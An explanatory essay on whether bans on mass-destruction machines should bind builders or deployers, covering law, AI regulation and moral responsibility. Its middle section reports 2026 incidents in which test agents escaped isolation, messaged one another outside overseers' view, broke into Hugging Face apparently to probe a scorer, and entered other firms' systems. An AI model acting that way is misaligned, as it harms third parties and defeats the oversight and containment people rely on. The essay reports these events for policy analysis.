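# Should a ban on deploying machines capable of mass destruction bind those who deploy them or those who build them?

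## Builders, deployers and the kinds of rule that can bind them

A ban on machines capable of mass destruction can bind the people who deploy them, the people who build them, or both. In 2009, Robin Murphy, a rescue-robotics engineer at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an automation-safety researcher at Ohio State University, proposed three laws of responsible robotics. The first forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". Murphy and Woods were thinking of robots in general, from surgical devices to driverless cars, but their first law has the same form as a ban on deploying machines that could kill hundreds of people, because both regulate a human's decision to deploy a machine.

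Arguments about such a ban involve three roles. The builder designs, trains or manufactures the machine (AI statutes usually say "developer" or "provider"). The deployer decides to put it to use. The operator runs or supervises it while it works, and may be the deployer or a soldier, employee or contractor under the deployer's orders. One organisation can hold all three roles, as a university laboratory does when it drives its own experimental car on a public road.

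### Rules for robots and rules for people

According to Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), Murphy and Woods wrote their laws as an alternative to the Three Laws of Robotics, which date from 1942 and are the work of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. His second tells the robot to obey human orders and his third tells it to protect itself, and each gives way to the laws before it. All three bind the machine, which could only follow them if it could recognise people, foresee harm and weigh one duty against another. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods says that Asimov drew his plots from situations in which the laws fail. Murphy and Woods also object that the legal system treats a robot as a product, so after an accident people look for whoever set it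 up wrongly or failed to stop it, and a rule addressed to the robot leaves that person out.

Murphy and Woods's first law reads as a rule for deployers, but their other two also place demands on builders. The second requires a robot to respond to humans as fits their roles, so it might obey a supervisor but ignore a hacker. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to the right human. Both laws are worded as requirements on the robot, but it takes a builder to make a robot that meets them. A deployer can refuse to use a machine that hands over control badly, but usually cannot fix the handover. Murphy and Woods complain that robots often lack a reliable routine for returning home when the radio signal drops, and they argue that calling an accident unpredictable does not relieve the designers of responsibility. Ohio State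 University seems right to have described the laws as a set for the organisations that "develop and deploy robots".

Participants at a robotics retreat held by the UK research councils for engineering and for the humanities in September 2010 drafted five principles for robotics. These went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016), addressing them to "designers, builders and users". The first principle is that nobody should design robots whose only or main purpose is to kill or hurt people, although it makes an exception for national security. The second is that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and that both design and operation should comply with existing law. The other three are that robots should be safe and secure by design, that they should not deceive vulnerable users, and that it should be possible to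 find out who is legally responsible for any given robot.

The first of these principles limits what builders may design. Boden and colleagues concede that a creative person could use almost any robot for violence. They compare robots with knives, which people use to spread butter and to stab each other, and with guns, which farmers use against pests. Most societies control such tools without banning them. The principle therefore permits multi-use machines and forbids only designs whose main purpose is to hurt people.

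The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the drafters first wanted to say, without exception, that robots should not be usable as tools for killing. Most of those present had pacifist leanings and liked the idea. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the drafters came to think that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce their influence. Bryson maintains that a rule against armed robots in civil society is still worth having. The exception would, however, greatly weaken a ban on deploying machines capable of mass destruction, since states are the most likely buyers of such machines.

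The principles also don't settle how builders and users should divide the blame. Bryson would hold a robot's manufacturer exactly as responsible for its working to specification as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool. Boden and colleagues suggest a register, like the UK's record of each car's keeper, so that an injured person has somewhere to start. They add that designer and user might share the fault when a design problem and the user's modifications both contribute to an accident. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the principles, Boddington (2016) argues that manufacture and on-the-spot use each need explicit treatment, and that if robots are never responsible, every robot that replaces a person removes a responsible agent.

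### The act, the person bound and the person who pays

Saying that a ban "should fall on" deployers or builders conflates three questions: which act the rule forbids, whom it binds, and who goes to prison or pays when somebody breaks it. Making a machine, possessing it, releasing it (handing it to others who can then run it themselves), deploying it and using it are different acts, and a legislature can forbid any of them without forbidding the rest.

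Legal theory has long separated what a rule requires, whom it binds and what sanction follows a breach. The jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), distinguished what a norm requires from who must do it, which he called the norm's "personal sphere of validity". Some norms, for example, hold only for Catholics or only for the Swiss. The sanction is a third element, an act of coercion that the legal order directs against the individual responsible for the breach. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew similar distinctions in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). In his scheme, a prescription has a content, which is the act, and a subject, which is the agent the rule is addressed to. He treats the sanction separately from both.

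Von Wright also describes the captain of an overloaded boat who announces that someone ought to leave but doesn't order any particular passenger to go. On his analysis, the captain may have ordered the passengers as a group to make sure that one of them leaves, and the group still has to decide which one. A rule that told builders, sellers and deployers collectively to prevent a massacre would have the same weakness, because each could wait for another to act.

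An invented case shows how much the three answers can differ. A firm makes a swarm of two hundred small drones that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lawyers and diplomats call this an autonomous weapon system. The firm sells the swarm to a militia. The militia's commander orders an attack on a rival town, a young recruit presses the launch button, and the drones kill or seriously injure seventy people. The firm is the builder, the militia under its commander is the deployer, and the recruit is the operator. A legislature could have tried to prevent this with any of the following rules, among others.

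| Act the rule forbids | Who must obey it | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the swarm | The commander and the recruit | The commander, who goes to prison |
| Launching the swarm | The commander and the recruit | The firm, which compensates the victims |
| Selling the swarm to an armed group | The firm | The firm's directors, who go to prison |
| Making the swarm at all | The firm and its engineers | The firm's parent company, which pays a fine |

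The rule that forbids the militia to launch but makes the firm that built the machine pay for violations is hard to classify. A newspaper would call it a ban on deployment, but someone who says "ban deployment, not development" could support or oppose it. The arrangement is not unusual, since the law often makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work.

Whether seventy victims amount to large-scale destruction depends on which threshold is used. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act first set the threshold at 100 people, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York later lowered it to California's figure, according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency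 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The attack on the town would therefore count in California and under New York's present wording, but not under New York's original wording. Legislators wrote these numbers for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and not for drones, so they are only a rough guide to scale. Both laws also list deployment among a developer's own activities, which is one more reason not to assume that a rule about deployment doesn't bind builders.

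### Kinds of rule

A prohibition can be flat or conditional. Murphy and Woods's first law is conditional, since a deployer who meets the standards may go ahead. A flat prohibition on launching self-directing swarms would rule out the militia's launch, however carefully it had trained its recruits.

A licence combines a general prohibition with permission for those who satisfy an authority. Von Wright distinguishes weak permission, where the authority has not forbidden the act, from strong permission, where it has considered the act and decided to allow it. He observes that new kinds of act appear as human skills develop, and that a lawmaker may not yet have taken a position on them. So a novel weapon can start out with weak permission. Once a licensing scheme covers the weapon, nobody may build, sell or deploy it, depending on the scheme, without the authority's permission. Murphy and Woods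 recall a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the permissions it needed, and had to stop in Kansas. The team had broken a rule without hurting anyone, and the purpose of a licence is to let the authority step in before there is any harm.

Criminal liability exposes a person to punishment by the state, usually only if they acted with a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The commander in the invented case would be easy to convict on that basis if he were caught. The firm's sales director would be harder to convict. Her liability would depend largely on what she knew of the militia's plans, and on whether the offence was helping with the attack or merely selling to an armed group.

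Negligence and strict liability are mainly rules about compensation. Under negligence, a person pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victims in the town would have to show, for instance, that the firm never checked its buyer, or left out a remote shut-off that a careful manufacturer would have fitted. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careless, so the background check and the shut-off might reduce the number of victims but would not excuse the firm from compensating anyone still harmed. This is the civil meaning of "strict liability"; in criminal law, the term refers to offences that require no guilty mind.

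Neither compensation rule forbids anything by itself. A firm that expects to pay for seventy casualties may cancel the sale, but it may also buy insurance or raise its price and sell anyway without breaking either rule. An argument that builders should pay therefore does not establish that they should stop building. A prohibition can also lack a sanction. Murphy and Woods attach no penalty to their first law, and Boden and colleagues say they did not intend their principles as hard-and-fast laws. On Kelsen's account, both sets of rules would be closer to morality than to law. He writes that law and morality both forbid murder, but that the law does so by directing some designated person to apply coercion to the murderer.

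### The case for each side in brief

Those who would bind deployers point out that the deployer chooses the place, time and target. The same machine may be used to search rubble for survivors or to attack a town, and the builder often cannot foresee which, especially when users modify what they buy. A ban on building the machine would prevent the rescues as well as the attacks. A ban on deploying it keeps the good uses, and it also covers people who stole the machine, imported it or assembled it themselves, who may never have dealt with a builder within the legislature's jurisdiction.

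Those who would bind builders point out that the builder acts earlier and usually knows the machine better. It can leave out a dangerous function, fit a shut-off or decline to sell. One such decision can cover every copy, whereas a rule for deployers has to work on each buyer separately. A militia may ignore the ban, hide from the courts and have no assets to compensate victims. The firm that supplied it is more likely to be traceable, able to pay compensation and deterred by penalties. A ban that applies only when a commander orders deployment depends on his willingness to obey it, because he already has the machine.

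## Where building ends and deployment begins

In the invented case of the drone swarm, a firm built the machine and a militia deployed it, so the builder and the deployer were clearly distinct. Many AI models never change hands in that way. A company may rent out access to a model that stays on its own computers, publish the model for anyone to copy, use it only in-house, or have a contractor test it. A ban on deployment would bind different people in each arrangement, and in some, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model has been deployed at all.

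To tell building from deployment, it helps to ask who decides whether the machine runs, who can stop it and who can alter it. Here are rough answers for a weapon sold to an army and for four ways of handling an AI model.

| Arrangement | Who decides that it runs | Who can stop it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon sold to an army | The army | The army, and the maker if it kept a remote shut-off | The army within the limits of the design, and the maker through updates |
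| Model offered through a paid interface | The customer for each task, and the builder for the service as a whole | Either of them | The builder alters the model; the customer alters its instructions and tools |
| Model with open weights | Anyone who has a copy | Whoever is running that copy | Anyone who has a copy |
| Builder's internal deployment | The builder | The builder | The builder |
| System run by an outside tester | The builder orders the test and the tester starts it | Either, if it is watching | The builder alters the model; the tester alters its surroundings |

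### Selling, renting and publishing

Once an army receives an autonomous weapon, its commanders decide when to launch it, and they can call it back if the design allows. The maker influences the weapon's use mostly through choices it made before delivery. It may keep some control through maintenance contracts or software updates, but an army has good reason to refuse a remote shut-off that an enemy might learn to trigger. A rule against deployment would bind the army, and the maker only if it could still block a launch.

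With a paid interface, the builder keeps the model's weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a short program uses them to turn a request into an answer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks trying to break AI agents, which are models equipped to take actions such as sending email or running programs. They call the person who sets up an agent its owner and the company that supplies the model its provider. The provider shapes the agent's behaviour through training and built-in limits, and the owner shapes it through written instructions, settings and permissions, which the owner can later withdraw.

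Some of these agents ran on Claude Opus, a closed model from the AI company Anthropic, and others on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open. The owner had the same powers in both cases, but Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Claude, while the builder of an open model can't cut off a copy that somebody else hosts. A closed model runs only on computers that its builder controls, so the builder takes part in every deployment. A law against deploying a dangerous model would therefore bind the builder of a closed model even if the law never mentioned building.

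### Howard's case for leaving release free

The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard thinks legislators should make use of the difference between releasing a model and deploying it. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticises SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that repeatedly used "deploy" and "release" without defining either. Howard defines release as making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for money. Deployment is creating and running a system that uses them, as part of an application or an interface for other programs. Meta released a model when it published the weights of Llama 3, and OpenAI deployed one when it put GPT-4o behind ChatGPT. A company can also deploy a model it trained entirely in-house, and Howard sees no safety reason to treat internal deployment differently.

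Howard wants the law to regulate the deployment of models but not their release. He argues that a model's weights are only numbers, and running the model only produces more numbers. Harm becomes possible when somebody connects the output to something it can affect, such as an email account or a police force's patrol schedule. Inspectors can then test the resulting system, which can include human oversight and monitoring of inputs and outputs. Howard thinks a developer can build such safeguards into a system but not into a bare model, because whoever receives the model can retrain it.

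A model can be retrained quickly. In Howard's example, modifying the Chinese model Qwen 2 to make Dolphin took about 0.03% as long as the original training, yet it changed the model's description of Taiwan from an inseparable part of China to a sovereign state. The bill's sponsor had proposed to free the original developer from liability only if the later training used more than 25% of the original computation. Howard infers that nobody could ever show a model to be safe before release, since its recipients could change it within hours. A law that required such proof would ban the release of every model it covered. It would barely affect the largest companies, because they mostly deploy models without releasing them. Universities and volunteers would lose access to the best models, as would the safety researchers who need the weights to study how a model works.

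The main reply starts from Howard's own concession that nobody can confine a released model to a chosen group, because anyone can copy its weights and code. So a builder that discovers a week after release that its model can help to kill on a large scale cannot recall it. The builder may not know who has copies, and some of those people will live beyond the reach of the legislature's police and courts. A ban on deployment would apply to them but could not be enforced. The builder's decision to publish was the last point at which one identifiable party could have kept the model from everyone who now has a copy. Howard also grants that another developer could always strip the safeguards out of open software, and says that regulation can only define what is legal.

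Few people would say that the law should ignore the sale of a drone to a militia because the drone does nothing in its crate. The fact that model weights do nothing on their own therefore settles little. Howard replies that a pen and paper can also help someone design a weapon of mass destruction. The comparison is fair for tools that leave the user to supply nearly all the dangerous knowledge, but it is weaker for a model that supplies much of that knowledge itself. How much a given model supplies has to be measured.

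Howard's point about proof of safety is harder to dismiss. If the law can't require proof without banning release, then a badly drafted law would do a lot of harm and prevent little. But a supporter of the ban could accept that premise and conclude that a model known to be capable of mass destruction should not be released. The dispute is then about which models have that capability and how reliably anyone can tell before release. Howard's proposal seems right for harms like fraud or biased policing software, where the authorities can find the deployer after the first victims and protect other people. It offers much less protection when the first deployment could kill hundreds.

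### Roles in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers from deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

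A company that builds a system becomes its provider only when it markets the system or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. A company that builds a system for its own staff and has them use it is both provider and deployer. Someone who publishes a model for free can also be a provider, though Howard would prefer otherwise. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded copy at home would usually not count as a deployer.

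The Act also lets people change roles. Article 25 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although the parties may divide the duties differently by contract;
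- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Broadly, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a company buys a general-purpose chat system and sets it to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of the ranking system, because hiring is a high-risk use. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over information and give technical help unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

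This is a sensible way to make duties follow control. It also addresses a problem the table leaves open, because a person who alters a machine has in effect finished building it. It works best when that person has a registered office. If someone anonymously strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, they acquire a provider's duties that no authority can enforce, while the original provider may no longer have its own. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 25 would not determine who is responsible for a weapon sold to an army.

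### A builder running its own model

Internal deployment should be the easiest arrangement to classify, because the builder decides everything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped the isolated computers where OpenAI had placed them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also gained control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI's technical report describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

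OpenAI built the models and ran them, and outsiders suffered the damage. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it, and learned the answer days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

It is harder to say who decided on the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the models' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had decided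 to run the models, but nobody there had decided that they should attack Hugging Face. Whether this leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, depends partly on what people at OpenAI knew.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, OpenAI reports, staff on call traced suspicious activity to one of the cyber tests and said there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, the company took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's monitoring did not pick up the activity that led to its discovery until July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several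 warnings. Only OpenAI could have stopped the run, but the leaders responsible for its response did not yet understand what was happening.

OpenAI blames both its models' behaviour and its own precautions. It had not applied the safeguards it uses for customer products to these tests. It also had not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it now believes they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. New rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. All of this is OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood had agreed to leave the company's investigation and planned remedies out of their study.

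In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, with and without the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. With them, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, a ban that took effect only when the public gained access would cover only the safer of the two setups.

### Tests run by an outside firm

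In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered the systems of real organisations during tests by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. The models had gained internet access that they should not have had. The developers had built the models and Irregular had set up the tests, so each could blame the other.

Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation, which it did not name. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, Meta's testing partner (quoted in Willison, 2026). US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote to Meta's chief executive, not Irregular's, that misconfigurations by testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were so high. She asked what isolation Meta's own standards required, whether its employees had watched the test live, and who at Meta could approve running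 a model with fewer refusals. Her questions imply that a builder who hires a tester remains answerable for the test.

Google's case happened earlier but came out later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and that Google confirmed this in September. In at least one case, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Google's vice-president for security engineering said that her team had contacted the companies and worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing. Google said that the model stopped each time it reached a real company. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google chose not to publicise the incidents because it considered that its safety measures had worked. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's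 Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also denied that the companies were harmed. The affected companies have not given their own account, so these claims rest on Google's word.

Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Valverde (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The account shows that a builder can halt tests it has contracted out. Anthropic began reading test transcripts on July 23, saw signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Two of those organisations said they had not noticed anything, PBS reports. Anthropic stopped the tests only after reading the transcripts, when the intrusions were already over.

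Irregular acknowledged issues "on our end" and said it had fixed them. It also told reporters that Gemini should never have been able to go online. But one anonymous source familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that tests of this kind usually allow internet access. If the source is right, the developers and the tester could each leave the safeguards to the other, like the passengers in Von Wright's overloaded boat.

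### Whether a ban on deployment covers a test

Nobody reported deaths or injuries from any of these incidents, which were far smaller than the disasters a ban would aim to prevent. They are still useful for testing the wording of a ban, because a more dangerous machine could escape from a test in the same way.

Howard's definition would probably cover them, though it is not clear when it would begin to apply. He says a model still in training is already deployed if somebody connects its inputs and outputs to external systems. The companies had intended to prevent or limit such connections. If only a connection outside the isolated environment counts, they deployed their models when the isolation failed, without having decided to. If connecting a model to an isolated computer is enough, almost every serious test of an agent is a deployment, and a ban on deploying dangerous machines would forbid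 the tests that show whether a machine is dangerous.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this means planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. A prototype would probably be exempt if its builder never meant to release it and tested it on computers the builder believed were isolated, even if it ended up inside another company's network. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale.

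Everyday usage doesn't settle when deployment begins. OpenAI describes its tests as a way to choose safeguards for deployment, which implies that deployment comes after testing. Blunt Rochester, writing about Meta's test, refers to the risks of "deploying pre-release models internally", even though an outside firm ran the test.

There are good reasons for a ban to leave room for tests. OpenAI switched off certain safeguards to measure what its models could do at full strength, and a builder that never did this would know less about what it was about to sell. But a model at full strength is also the most likely to do damage if it escapes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from actual use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Developers may respond by making tests more realistic, with real software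 and live connections, but the more realistic the test, the more harmful an escape would be.

Suppose the firm in the invented case tests its drone swarm on a fenced range, and the drones fly over the fence and attack the town. The firm has not deployed the swarm in the ordinary sense, so a ban on deployment might not cover the attack. A separate rule could permit tests on condition that the machine stays contained, and hold the firm responsible if it escapes. If an outside company runs the range, the rule would need to say which company must contain the machine and which must check the containment. The outside company is better placed to contain it because it controls the network on which the model runs. Checking is better left to the firm, which knows what safeguards it has removed and can withdraw the model from every tester at once.

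Such a rule would work only if there were a builder or a professional tester to bind. OpenAI expects many models from outside the company, including open ones, to soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in giving that warning. But if the prediction is correct, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the experiment with a downloaded copy, and the model's builder would have no control over how well that person contained it.

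## Whether a deployer's free choice relieves the builder of blame

A builder that cannot control what strangers do with its machine has an obvious defence, which is that the strangers chose to do it. People who would bind only deployers can turn this defence into an argument:

1. Building a machine harms no one.
2. Harm follows only if someone freely and knowingly deploys the machine.
3. When a person's free and informed act brings about a harm, nobody who acted earlier is to blame for it.
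4. So the deployer alone is to blame.

In the invented case of the drone swarm, the firm's lawyers would say that the drones were harmless in their crates and that the militia's commander freely ordered the attack. When machines pick their own targets, a deployer may not always know what he is setting off, and nobody at OpenAI chose the attack on Hugging Face. But if the drones do exactly what the commander expects, the lawyers' argument depends on whether building them is harmless and whether his choice relieves the firm of blame.

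### The rule about intervening acts

The idea that a deployer's free choice relieves the builder of blame draws on *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, in which the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described how judges and ordinary people trace a harm to its cause. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) quotes their principle that a later person's "free, deliberate and informed" act normally relieves an earlier person of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only if the two were not acting in concert and the later person intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

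English judges have adopted the rule. In *Kennedy (no 2)*, a man supplied a drug, and the user injected it himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, doubts that an addict craving his next dose is a good example of a free agent. Still, the rule fits the way people usually think, though they could be wrong. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's claim that people look for a human choice when they pick out a cause.

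Even when applied strictly, the rule does not clear every builder. It does not cover people who act together, and the English lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended a strict version of it, still held accomplices responsible alongside the last person to make a free choice. The rule is also weaker outside criminal law. The encyclopedia entry "Causation in the Law" describes an English case in which young offenders on an outing vandalised some yachts. The government department in charge of the offenders could be liable for the damage because their vandalism was rather predictable.

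In *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejects the rule as an account of moral blame, concluding that there is nothing special about intervening agents. Other people are often hard to foresee and control, which can reduce the blame of someone who acted earlier, but an unforeseeable storm can reduce it too. Bazargan-Forward offers two cases that help show this. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal takes it for a destructive joyride. In the other, he forgets the parking brake on a night when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into someone's property. The worker was careless both times, and it would be odd to excuse him only when there was a vandal.

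On Zimmerman's view, the drone firm's blame depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented. A firm that sold to a militia after hearing it threaten the town could not escape blame on the grounds that the commander acted freely. A firm whose drones a gang stole from a well-guarded depot might be blameless because it had taken proper care, not because the thieves acted freely.

Zimmerman adds in *Sharing Responsibility*, also from 1985, that one person's responsibility does not shrink merely because others are responsible for the same outcome. The commander may be fully to blame for the seventy casualties, but the argument for binding deployers alone assumes without justification that the commander is also solely to blame. Courts that award damages usually avoid this mistake. According to the encyclopedia entry, the default rule in common-law countries is that everyone who substantially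 helped cause the harm is liable for the whole sum.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, compares two killings. In one, Stringer shoots Mouzone. In the other, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone in revenge. Stringer intends Mouzone's death in both cases, and each plan has an 80% chance of success. Blomberg considers Stringer fully to blame in both cases and Omar fully to blame for the killing he carries out. No legal system that Blomberg knows of would convict Stringer of anything in the revenge case, and he allows that there might be policy reasons for that.

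The comparison depends on Stringer wanting Mouzone dead, but arms makers sell weapons for money and seldom want a massacre. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's crime is also partly to blame for it. Partial blame seems about right for a firm that sold the swarm without asking what it was for.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the more predictable a later act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not the act was free. The article applies this test to *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over her former lover as he slept. After months of constant pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, and doctors carried it out. Because his request and the doctors' decision were both deliberate and informed, the trial judge withdrew the murder charge.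 The Court of Appeal restored it, but the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. The article argues that she plainly caused the death under Feinberg's test, because only overwhelming suffering had led the man to choose it.

Feinberg's approach gives reasons both for and against blaming a weapons supplier. The commander's attack may have been entirely predictable, which counts against the firm. But the firm did nothing to make him want to attack, and Feinberg also thought that an act belongs more to the person who does it when little was needed to prompt him. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. Supplying a weapon gives an opportunity, which may be why lawyers rarely say that an arms dealer caused a massacre and instead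 prosecute him for helping with it.

These arguments do not make the builder as blameworthy as the deployer. Selling a weapon usually creates less risk than firing it, since the buyer may never use it. If there is a 50% chance that the militia attacks and an 80% chance that an attack kills someone, the sale carries a 40% risk of death and the order to launch carries an 80% risk. Bazargan-Forward accepts this reasoning but thinks it incomplete, because a seller can sometimes create more risk than the person who finally acts. Suppose a seller leaves out a rifle that a dangerous marksman will almost certainly pick up, but someone with terrible aim gets there first and fires it. The seller created more risk than the person who fired.

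Bazargan-Forward's own explanation is that the deployer wrongs both the victims and the supplier. The deployer wrongs the supplier by using what the supplier did for an end the supplier rejects, which leaves the supplier answerable for the result. This gives a careless builder a grievance against the deployer, though a firm that shared the militia's aims would have none. Either way, the victims keep their claim against the builder. If the vandal in the bulldozer case escapes, the owners of the damaged property can still demand compensation from the careless worker.

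### Forge's case against designing weapons

The philosopher John Forge thinks that designing a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever anyone later does with it. Jai Galliott, who studies the ethics of military technology, disagrees with him in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). Galliott accepts that designers share responsibility for what their weapons do, but concludes that they should design them.

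Forge holds that harming someone is wrong unless there is good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm, and he applies the same test to providing the means to harm. He thinks a weapon's designer can never pass this test, because designs last for decades and other people can copy them. Paul Mauser's firm designed a carbine in 1898, and the Nazi killing squads in the Soviet Union used it to murder Jews more than forty years later. Soviet T-34 tanks helped defeat Germany, and the Soviet Union later used tanks of the same design to put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

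Forge distinguishes designing a weapon from manufacturing it. He considers the wartime Soviet tank factories justified because they supplied a particular army in a war whose purpose was clear. A designer has no such assurance, since others can build from the same drawings at any time and in any country. The word "builder" covers both designers and manufacturers, but Forge's argument is much stronger against designers. A published AI model is closer to a design than to a tank, because anyone can copy it.

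Galliott objects that the same reasoning would condemn car designers, since cars kill people too. Forge answers by dividing an artefact's purposes into three kinds. The primary purpose is what its designer made it to do. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when soldiers end a standoff by threatening to shoot. A secondary purpose is accidental, such as standing a flower in a rifle barrel. Forge holds that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose, which for a weapon is killing. Running people over is only a secondary purpose of a truck. This distinction answers the car objection, but it gives Forge no argument against the builder of a general-purpose machine that is also very good at killing.

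He is less clear about how far the responsibility goes. He first says that a designer is responsible for providing a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to expect her weapon to be used in the conflict in which they occurred. Later he says that Mikhail Kalashnikov, who began work on his rifle in 1941, was among those responsible for its use in East Germany in 1953, though Kalashnikov could not have foreseen it. The first position seems better, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve blame for every shot fired from a rifle that at least ten countries have manufactured.

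Forge's main argument also has a gap. His principle requires good reason to believe that a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but his examples show only that no designer can be sure every use will be justified. A designer might expect some bad uses and still reasonably expect the weapon to do more good than harm overall. To close the gap, Forge would have to show that nobody can make even that rough estimate. He might be able to show this for a rifle that will circulate for a century, but it is less obvious that he could for a system that shoots down missiles.

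Galliott's positive case rests on defence. He thinks that states have to settle some conflicts by force, and that if responsible manufacturers withdraw, less reputable ones will take over the work. He adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would stop armies from using them against an enemy's autonomous weapons. Forge replies that if everyone agreed to the ban, there would be no enemy machines to counter. But nobody can count on everyone agreeing, and Forge's reply does not cover a state that gives up the weapons while its neighbour keeps them.

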